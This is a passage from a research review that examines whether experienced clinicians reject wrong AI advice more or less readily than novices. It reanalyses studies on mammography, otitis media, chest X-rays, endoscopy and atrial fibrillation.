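Experts who are right more often on their own will reject more wrong advice than novices simply by keeping their first answers. A higher rejection rate is therefore not conclusive evidence that experts check advice against memory unless the study also recorded what they thought before seeing the advice. Cases in which an expert's first answer was wrong and the advice was right are more informative. An expert who checks advice against memory should switch at least as readily as a novice in these cases, while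 a stubborn expert will switch less readily.

It also follows that the advantage should disappear when nobody has relevant memories. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, created that situation by inventing a disease and a drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience decided which of 60 fictitious patients to treat. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were uninformative because, in both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

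The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the first label and 56% of those with the second. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. So experienced doctors can believe a false label when they have no cases of their own to compare it with. But the experiment did not include a familiar disease, so it cannot show that remembered cases would have protected them. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible for doctors who knew nothing about the disease.

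### Seeing the algorithm err, and discounting advice in general

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. They ran five experiments with 2,367 people from a university laboratory and an online work platform. In the first, participants used application files to forecast how well business students had done. Some practised on 15 students and saw each student's true result alongside their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

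People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the task about business students and 90–97% larger in the task about airline passengers. Of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. The airline result held in a direct replication with 1,036 people, which Dietvorst and colleagues ran because some of their earlier studies had given weaker results.

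The confidence ratings show that this mechanism differs from the one Lee and Moray proposed. Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in the model but did not raise their confidence in themselves. In another of the five experiments, however, making the bonus easier to earn raised people's confidence in their own forecasts without changing their confidence in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model. Both mechanisms can therefore operate in the same task. Most people who were equally confident in themselves and the model chose their own forecasts.

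In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that many later writers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' work as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, but participants in that work preferred the model or were indifferent before they had seen any errors. In an experiment without feedback by Logg and colleagues, 66% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over their own. Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which people kept preferring an expert system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, so aversion after an error is not universal.

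Aversion of this kind depends on familiarity with the tool. If a consultant and a junior start using an aid at the same time, their aversion should begin to differ only if the consultant notices more of its mistakes. After noticing a mistake, an averse user should reject more of the aid's right advice as well as more of its wrong advice. A user who rejects more advice only in the kind of case where the aid failed has learnt something useful about the aid and should not be described as averse.

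Experts may also discount advice whatever its source. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, mostly working for the US government, with 301 online workers. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, then saw advice and could revise their estimates. Half learned that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from people. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the usual 30% or so in such experiments. When the advice came from the algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'.

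The loss of accuracy suggests under-reliance, but it rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar result from 1986, when Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found that expertise in a subject reduced people's reliance on algorithmic forecasts and made their performance worse.

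*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people discount advice or check it, because it reports results for right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether examples of praise for a student were effective. The AI's label was wrong in 4 of every 20 examples. Without the AI, the two groups were about equally accurate (69.6% and 71.4%), so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain their results with it.

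| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI label | Online workers, no AI | Online workers, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |

The first row is calculated from the reported averages. Correct labels helped the tutors about half as much as they helped the online workers, and wrong labels harmed them about two-thirds as much. If training had taught the tutors to recognise the AI's mistakes, they would have avoided the harm and kept the benefit. The tutors were on average only 22 years old, so these results are evidence about training but provide little evidence about long experience.

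If experienced clinicians are generally reluctant to take advice, they should reject more of it than novices do, whether it is right or wrong and whether it comes from a colleague or a program. If they discount the program but listen to an equally accurate colleague, their reluctance is specific to algorithms. If they reject no more correct advice than novices do, that would be evidence against general discounting.

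### Years without useful feedback

The experts in these accounts may or may not have real skill. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposite views of expert intuition, agreed on two conditions under which it deserves trust. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have learned them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Their examples of real skill include neonatal intensive care nurses, who can sometimes spot an infection before tests detect it. People can grow confident without these conditions, and Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

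Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that physicians often do not learn whether their diagnoses were right. A dispatcher who gives a caller low priority may never hear whether the patient got worse. After ten years of such decisions, the dispatcher may feel sure of them but have had little chance to improve.

If this explanation is correct, years in the job should predict how much advice people reject better than they predict how well people choose what to reject. Rejections of right and wrong advice would both rise with years, and the gap between them would not widen. It would count against the explanation if long-serving staff became more selective even where they seldom learn the outcome.

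Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which allows a more precise test within a single dispatch centre. Dispatchers can usually see when an ambulance arrives, so experience should help them more in catching bad arrival-time estimates than in catching bad risk scores.

Feedback is not always enough, however. The physicians in the invented-disease experiment learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered, but the false label still misled them, partly because of their own choices. They left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with about 13 of the others. Because treated patients recovered more often, an average physician would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, which made the label seem true. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing,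 and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

A dispatcher who always sends the first ambulance to the patient with the coloured mark has a similar problem, because the choice affects the outcomes the dispatcher would have to learn from.

### Responsibility, identity and workload

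Seniority brings responsibility as well as practice. Lee and See discuss a study from 2000 in which operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The results suggested that people may see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as entirely their own with a machine. A consultant who answers for a whole team's decisions might therefore be more reluctant than a junior to act on an aid's advice. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a senior cardiologist wanted to see first that an AI worked on the hospital's own patients. This may reflect responsibility, but anyone who knows that models can fail in a new hospital could reasonably ask for the same.

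Professional identity is harder to separate from self-confidence. Wolczynski and colleagues measured something close to professional identity by asking people how expert they considered themselves in personal finance, then gave them a series of financial decisions with AI advice. The advice was always sound and nobody learned how any decision turned out, but the self-rated experts accepted less of the advice as the series went on. Visible errors cannot have caused the decline, though a confident person may well treat disagreement as a sign that the AI is wrong.

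Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgment. In a second version of the task, the AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions. This raised acceptance of the remaining advice among the self-rated experts and tended to lower it among the others. The analysis was consistent with reduced effort as the reason. However, the self-rated experts considered themselves knowledgeable but were not necessarily professionals.

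Workload can also make people rely too much on automation. Lee and See describe experiments from 1993 in which people who had other tasks to do missed failures of a reliable automatic system. In an earlier experiment, people with no other tasks had caught almost all the failures. When researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots, the pilots missed failures too. Busy people probably do whatever takes least effort, which would mean following wrong advice if the system acts unless someone stops it, and ignoring right advice if using it takes extra work.

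An explanation based on workload is easy to fit to any result unless the researcher states beforehand which response takes less effort. An explanation based on responsibility is easier to test. Researchers could tell some clinicians of each rank that they alone will answer for the decision, and tell others that a colleague will share responsibility. If the difference between ranks is the same in both groups, responsibility does not explain it.

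### Predictions compared

The two rejection rates in the table below determine all four outcomes. "More" means more often than novices who see the same advice.

| Explanation | Experienced users reject wrong advice | Experienced users reject right advice | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence exceeds trust | More | More, unless they are confident mainly when right | Equally confident novices and experts rely on the aid differently |
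| Checking against remembered cases | More | No more | Rejection of right advice rises too, or the advantage persists in wholly unfamiliar cases |
| Aversion after seeing errors | More, once they have noticed errors | More, once they have noticed errors | Experts reject more before any error, or only in the kind of case where the aid failed |
| Discounting all advice | More | More | Experts accept equally accurate advice from a colleague |
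| Years without useful feedback | More | More, with no wider gap between the two rates | Staff grow more selective with years even where they seldom learn the outcome |
| Responsibility and identity | More | More | The difference between ranks stays the same when responsibility or self-rated expertise is equal |
| Workload | Less if following takes least effort, more if ignoring does | Less if following takes least effort, more if ignoring does | The difference between ranks remains when workload is equal |

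## Experiments in which some of the advice was wrong

To learn whether experienced clinicians reject wrong advice more often than beginners, researchers need many cases in which the advice is wrong. Decision aids in ordinary use seldom provide them, because their mistakes may be rare and often nobody learns the right answer. Researchers therefore choose past cases with an established diagnosis, add false advice to some of them, and give the same cases to people with different amounts of experience.

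Some of these experiments also record what participants decide before they see the advice, and others do not.

### False suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious of cancer and guides the next steps in a patient's care. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image from the start, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

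The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average time spent reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
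|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but the three groups hardly differed when the suggestions were correct. This is roughly the pattern to expect if experts check advice against what they know.

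But the radiologists never read these mammograms without suggestions, so the difference may only mean that experts are better at reading mammograms. Suppose the very experienced group would have rated 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly without help, which means the false suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If the inexperienced group would also have rated 60% correctly, the suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, their accuracy fell by 10 points, less than the experts' did. The published accuracy figures are consistent with both possibilities.

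Because the scale has several categories, a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy of 19.8% therefore doesn't mean that they followed the other 80.2% of the false suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly radiologists followed suggestions that were too high. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. This score is closer than accuracy to a measure of the advice's influence, though inexperienced radiologists may also rate mammograms too high without advice.

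The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, as Lee and Moray proposed, this group would follow almost any advice the AI gave.

### Losses measured against an unaided reading

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 medical students, doctors training in general practice and general practitioners in Sweden. Each participant first diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums without help, choosing between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI. The highest probability was on the right diagnosis for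 18 photographs and on a wrong one for three.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without an AI's markings. Some of the markings falsely indicated aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. For scans with these false markings, the table counts a reading as right if the reader rated the scan unremarkable. The counts imply that each group had three readers and that ten scans had false markings.

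| | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Loss in percentage points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eardrums** | | | | |
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years' work | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |
| **Brain scans** | | | | |
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% | 40 | 63% |
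| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% | 13 | 22% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% | 0 | 0% |

In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors were still right about twice as often as the students when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, more than any other group's, because they had more right answers to lose. But relative to their original accuracy, they lost 36%, compared with 51% for the students.

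The loss in points is the better measure of how much harm a faulty aid would do in a clinic, and on that measure experience gave no protection. The share lost is the better measure of how readily a clinician gives up a sound judgment, which is closer to the definition of over-reliance, because a student who is right about only 35% of the photographs cannot lose more than 35 points, however gullible. Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in those doctors' accuracy from 56% to 36%.

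In the brain-scan experiment, the three groups started at almost the same level, so both columns give the same ranking. The inexperienced readers lost most of their right answers, and the very experienced lost none. This is the clearest evidence here that experience can protect against false advice, but only three of the readers were very experienced.

The two experiments may disagree because the false advice about eardrums was harder to catch. Without help, participants were right about 41% of the photographs that later came with wrong advice, compared with 67% of the rest. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated how easily people follow bad advice. They also grouped doctors by years of clinical work, but even a doctor with 11 years of experience may have examined few eardrums closely.

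Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real model that had performed well on its test images but got only 12 of the experiment's 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands right. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each judged three randomly chosen examinations, at first without help. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the model, and finally the model's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

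When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, a loss of 9.6 points, and the qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6% to 64.3%, a loss of 4.3 points. This is weak evidence that qualification halves the loss, because the final figures rest on 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and they are averages across examinations, some of which very few people judged. Pooling all the decisions instead gives losses of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers.

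The comparison also mixes two units, because the unaided figures count judgments of single images and the final figures count judgments of a whole examination, made after the participant had seen every image in it. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so some of the change probably comes from seeing the other images. If seeing them helped, the figures understate the harm done by the wrong diagnoses.

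The students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the model's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. Yet the radiographers gained at least as much when the model was right (14.7 points against 13.0). They may have been more selective about when to change their minds, though the problem with the units affects these figures too.

### Right answers given up and wrong answers kept

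Because Hedman and colleagues knew each participant's first answer, they could also calculate two ratios that test the claim about novices and experts directly. They call the first one automation bias. It covers the cases in which the participant was right at first and the advice was wrong. Across all groups, participants ended with a wrong answer in 174 of these cases and kept the right one in 148:

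174 / 148 = 1.2

The ratio for clinging to a wrong answer, which they call detrimental algorithmic aversion, covers the cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the advice was right. Participants were still wrong afterwards in 746 of these cases and had corrected themselves in 784:

746 / 784 = 0.95

The published figure is 0.94. For both ratios, 1 means the bad outcome was as common as the good one, and lower is better. The percentages below are each group's ratio expressed as a share of cases.

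| | Ratio for being misled | Right answers given up after wrong advice | Ratio for clinging | Wrong answers still wrong after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Up to 5 years' work | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 0.68 | 40% |

The ratios for being misled and for clinging to a wrong answer both fall with experience. The most experienced doctors gave up a smaller share of their right answers and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. If novices over-relied on advice and experts under-relied on it, the ratio for clinging would rise with experience. Greater accuracy alone cannot explain both declines, because each ratio compares people who started from the same position, either right or wrong.

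The result also counts against two of the proposed explanations for the effect of experience. A general habit of discounting advice would have made the experienced doctors stick to their own initial answers more. Self-confidence would have done the same, unless they were confident mainly when they were right. Before seeing any advice, they were the most confident group, averaging 4.2 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.7 for doctors with up to five years' experience.

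The evidence is stronger for the fall in clinging than for the fall in being misled. Only three photographs came with wrong advice, so the 47% and 58% are shares of about 57 and 77 right answers, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A ratio of 0.9 is also poor, since it means giving up nearly half of one's right answers.

The ratios for clinging are based on many more answers, but some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The counts of decisions imply that participants were right in 78% of cases after right advice, while the accuracy figures give 83%. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Right advice reduced the students' errors by 45% and those of the most experienced doctors by 55%.

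Clinging was also associated with gender. The ratio was 1.2 for men and 0.82 for women, a difference nearly as large as that between the students and the most experienced doctors. The pattern is not universal. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues corrected only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice.

### Readiness to agree and ability to judge

In the eardrum experiment, the wrong advice always came with the same three difficult photographs. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing, for each participant, which two of eight chest X-rays came with wrong advice. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists. All participants saw the advice from the start.

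The radiologists' accuracy was 40.1 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was 37.5 points higher. These similar differences do not by themselves show that specialist training failed to protect against wrong advice.

That conclusion would be a mistake because of how the experiment scored the answers. Participants said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, so their accuracy was the share of advice they accepted when it was right and the share they rejected when it was wrong. The gap between these two scores reflects how readily people agree. Someone who agrees with 90% of all advice, whatever its quality, scores 90% with right advice and 10% with wrong advice, a gap of 80 points. Someone who tosses a coin has no gap on average, yet neither person can tell good advice from bad.

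Among the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both, so the remaining 44.2% must have rejected one. Overall, then, the radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice. Among the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 17.3% rejected both, so by the same calculation they rejected 38%. Adding the gaps of 40.1 points for the radiologists and 37.5 points for the other physicians to these rates gives the share of right advice each group accepted.

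| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 41 points |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 62% | 13 points |

The radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong, though they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. They accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong, so a general tendency to accept or reject advice can't explain the difference between the groups.

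The study by Gaube and colleagues is less informative about years of practice. More years were associated with higher accuracy among the radiologists but not among the other physicians. No measured characteristic of the participants, including years of practice, predicted who would follow wrong advice. Most participants were fairly junior, with an average of six years' experience.

Half of the participants in each specialty believed the advice came from an AI, and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

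A companion experiment shows why some of the advice needs to be wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gave participants only correct advice and sometimes marked the relevant place on the X-ray. The marks improved the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.7%. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be chance. Because all the advice was correct, somebody who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score. The marks may have helped the physicians see the problem or just made them more willing to agree.

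### Training and small numbers

The most striking contrast between beginners and trained clinicians comes from very few decisions. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. Eleven of the clinicians had completed their medical training. For two of the four children, a program underlined relevant behaviours in the record and suggested a diagnosis.

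Participants made the right decision in 62.5% of cases when the program was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong. Without the program, they made the right decision in 66.7% of cases.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 0 of 4 correct (0%) |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 correct (56%) | 4 of 6 correct (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues found that the effect of wrong advice depended on training (p = 0.031). They suggest that trained clinicians are usefully sceptical, but perhaps sometimes too sceptical. The evidence that they are too sceptical is a difference of two decisions, 11 out of 16 compared with 9 out of 16.

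The trainees' 0% is hardly more reliable. Only ten decisions involved wrong advice, and four of them were correct. If training made no difference and the decisions were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that all four correct decisions came from trained clinicians.

The results are also hard to interpret because the wrong advice concerned only two children, and one child's record still contained a statement that the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove. The program suggested that this child did not have autism. Two of the six participants who saw that suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the record without the program. Those three were all trainees.

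The result at least agrees with other work. Leroy and colleagues cite a study of wound diagnosis by Kücking and colleagues (2024), in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with wrong recommendations but did not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which errors in a model's advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy, the basics of how such systems work and fail.

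### Limits of planted errors

The aids in these experiments were wrong more often than most hospitals would probably tolerate. The advice was wrong for 14% of the eardrum photographs, 25% of the chest X-rays, 30% of the last 40 mammograms and 43% of the X-ray examinations that the radiographers judged. A participant who notices several mistakes in a quarter of an hour may become warier than a clinician who sees one a month. If so, the experiments understate how often clinicians in practice follow the wrong advice they receive.

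How often an aid is wrong also determines how much doctors should rely on it. Even the most experienced doctors were right about the eardrums only 80% of the time with the aid's help. They followed too much of the wrong advice, yet accepting every suggestion would have made them right 86% of the time.

Which cases come with the wrong advice matters just as much. In the eardrum experiment, it came with photographs that people already found difficult. The radiographers' model tended to be wrong on judgments people found easier. Without help, participants were right in 62% of the judgments where the model was wrong and in only 49% of those where it was right. In the weighting formula, people's errors were therefore positively correlated with the aid's in the first experiment and negatively correlated in the second. Clinicians can catch an aid's errors far more easily if it fails on cases they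 get right, which may be why the radiographers and students lost so little. Researchers who invent the errors also decide how easy they are to catch, and that choice could make the same clinicians look vigilant or gullible.

When a researcher makes up an aid's suggestions, the aid also has no real strengths and weaknesses to discover. A radiologist who works with a real program for a year might learn that it struggles with a certain kind of image. In grading the evidence, Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research, and calls results "demonstrated" only if they come from randomised or prospective studies with a suitable comparison.

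Most of the planted errors were wrong diagnoses or false alarms, but an aid can also fail by flagging nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers.

No patient was at risk in any of these experiments. The eardrum photographs appeared on a screen for 30 seconds each, and 43% of the participants in the radiography study used a mobile phone. People may take less care when nothing depends on the answer, and they cannot examine the child again or ask a colleague, as a worried doctor would at work. But a dispatcher with callers waiting may have less time to think than someone taking part in an online study. People at work could therefore handle wrong advice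 better or worse than these participants did, and this could vary from job to job.

The groups of experts were small, though in the mammography study this is less serious than it looks. The five very experienced radiologists varied little. When the suggestions were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy was about 34% to 57% for this group and about 10% to 29% for the 11 inexperienced radiologists, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. However, five people are too few to show whether the advantage comes from years of practice, from specialisation or from the kind of radiologist who stays with mammography for a decade.

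Participants chose between categories, so nobody could measure a partial move towards the advice, which is the most important limit for anyone interested in point estimates. The brain-scan experiment captured more detail because readers rated their suspicion on a scale, and false markings shifted the inexperienced readers' ratings across its whole range. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which doctors training in radiology saw a numerical risk of breast cancer, accompanied by a written interpretation. The scoring recorded only whether the trainee's category or management plan matched the AI's wrong one, so a trainee whose own estimate of the risk doubled without changing either would have counted as unaffected.

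Numerical advice is also harder to sort into good and bad, as this design requires. An estimate of 12 minutes for a trip that takes 13 is wrong, but a dispatcher is right to use it. To plant errors in arrival times, a researcher would have to decide how large an error makes the advice bad, which depends on the dispatcher's own accuracy. An estimate that is 5 minutes off would mislead a dispatcher who is usually within 3 minutes of the actual time but help one who is usually off by 10.

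## Studies of clinicians who reject correct advice

Clinicians also lose accuracy when they keep a wrong answer after an aid gives them the right one. In the eardrum experiment, experienced doctors did this less often than students. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about specialists who examine the gullet, but its tables support that conclusion only weakly.

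### Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer. Early cancers are hard to see through an endoscope, so the program in this study marks suspicious areas on the video. Twenty-two endoscopists from four countries watched 96 recorded examinations. They judged half of the videos alone first and then with the program, and the other half in the reverse order.

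The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of diagnoses, which roughly matches the half that the endoscopists first judged alone. The AI was right in 880 (85%). In 165 of those, the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong. That is 19% of the cases in which the AI was right and 16% of all pairs, which is the figure Roser and colleagues report.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 201 of 282 (71%) | 509 of 752 (68%) |
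| Right with the AI | 208 of 282 (74%) | 562 of 752 (75%) |
| Wrong at first, AI right: corrected the mistake | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right at first, AI right: changed to a wrong answer | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| Right at first, AI wrong: changed to a wrong answer | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Wrong in the end although the AI was right | 46 of 240 (19%) | 119 of 640 (19%) |

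Experts corrected a smaller share of their mistakes, which is consistent with the common claim about experts. But if the two groups behaved alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six, and more often if some endoscopists are more stubborn than others. The experts also made slightly fewer mistakes initially, so the two groups ended up wrong despite correct advice equally often. When the AI was wrong, both groups abandoned about the same share of their correct answers.

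Roser and colleagues write that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI was right (p = 0.042). Experts did so only five times in 183, so the result doesn't show that they often abandoned right answers out of hostility to the AI.

The test seems to have compared the share of each group's changed diagnoses that went from right to wrong. When the AI was right, the experts changed 21 diagnoses, five of them from right to wrong, and the non-experts changed 76, six of them from right to wrong. A chi-squared test on these 97 changes gives a p-value of 0.042. Roser and colleagues report the same value for the non-experts' greater tendency to correct mistakes, presumably because it is the same test. The experts' share of harmful changes therefore looks high partly because they made so few helpful ones. An exact test, which suits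 such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.056.

The study's abstract makes a related error in reporting that 9% of initially correct diagnoses changed to incorrect ones. The 9% is 11 of all 122 changes. The endoscopists abandoned fewer than 2% of the correct diagnoses that the AI confirmed. Roser and colleagues classify these 11 changes as algorithm aversion, which is doubtful because an endoscopist who drops an answer the AI has just supported may only have seen something different on a second viewing.

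The number of experts is unclear. Four are reported in the text, but 282 decisions are too many for four people with 48 videos each and would fit six. The others were not novices, having practised for ten years on average, compared with 15 for the experts. They were almost as accurate as the experts without the AI, but the experts were more confident with or without it. In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

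Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI suggestion. Roser and colleagues estimate that this would have made about 16% more cases right, but they overlook 55 cases where the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. The net gain would have been 110 cases, or about 11 percentage points.

### Atrial fibrillation

Cardiologists rejected correct advice about as often as wrong advice in a Kyoto experiment by Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*. Doctors choosing a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, want to know whether it has lasted more than a year, but patients often can't tell them. The researchers' model predicted this correctly for 36 of 44 test patients (81.8%).

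Ten cardiologists (group A) first answered alone. They then saw the model's answer and how much each patient characteristic had contributed to it, and answered again. Another ten (group B) did the same after seeing how group A had performed, so they would know the limits of cardiologists' judgment on this question.

The published averages are enough to work out how much right advice each group rejected. There were only two possible answers, so a cardiologist who differed from the model was wrong whenever the model was right, and right whenever it was wrong. Let *r* be the percentage of all cases in which group B rejected right advice and *s* the percentage in which it rejected wrong advice. Group B's final answers differed from the model's in 20.9% of cases and were right in 68.2%, so

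r + s = 20.9

r − s = 81.8 − 68.2 = 13.6

This gives an *r* of 17.25 and an *s* of 3.65. Dividing by the share of cases in which the model was right (81.8%) or wrong (18.2%) gives the last two rows of the table.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the model | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Right with the model | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| Final answer differed from the model's | 17.3% | 20.9% |
| Share of right advice rejected | 17% | 21% |
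| Share of wrong advice rejected | 20% | 20% |

Group B rejected about a fifth of the model's correct answers and about a fifth of its wrong ones, despite having seen how poorly other cardiologists did. Group A's result is less certain, because the discussion section gives its rate of disagreement with the model as 24.3%. If that figure is right, group A rejected 21% of correct advice and 39% of wrong advice, which would show a real but modest ability to tell them apart.

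Eighteen of the 20 cardiologists considered the size of the left atrium important, but the model gave it little weight and relied most on heart rate. Shimoo and colleagues suspect that atrial size was less informative than usual in this sample. All the patients were due to have a procedure to correct their heart rhythm, and doctors tend not to offer it to people with a very enlarged atrium. If so, the cardiologists were relying on a sign that is more useful in their wider practice than it was for these patients.

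Shimoo and colleagues showed that specialists can reject a lot of good advice. Their study did not compare junior and senior cardiologists, so it does not show that specialists reject this advice because of their experience.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

The endoscopists and cardiologists had to choose between diagnoses, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists for probabilities, which can show a partial move towards the advice. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past cases, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability for each possible finding, or both. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

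The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not improve their average accuracy. The AI's predictions made them more accurate when it gave a finding a very low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

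To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without the AI. They worked with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common its result is among patients who have the finding than among those who don't. Someone who combines independent evidence correctly multiplies their own odds by this ratio. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, and the radiologists' answers fitted

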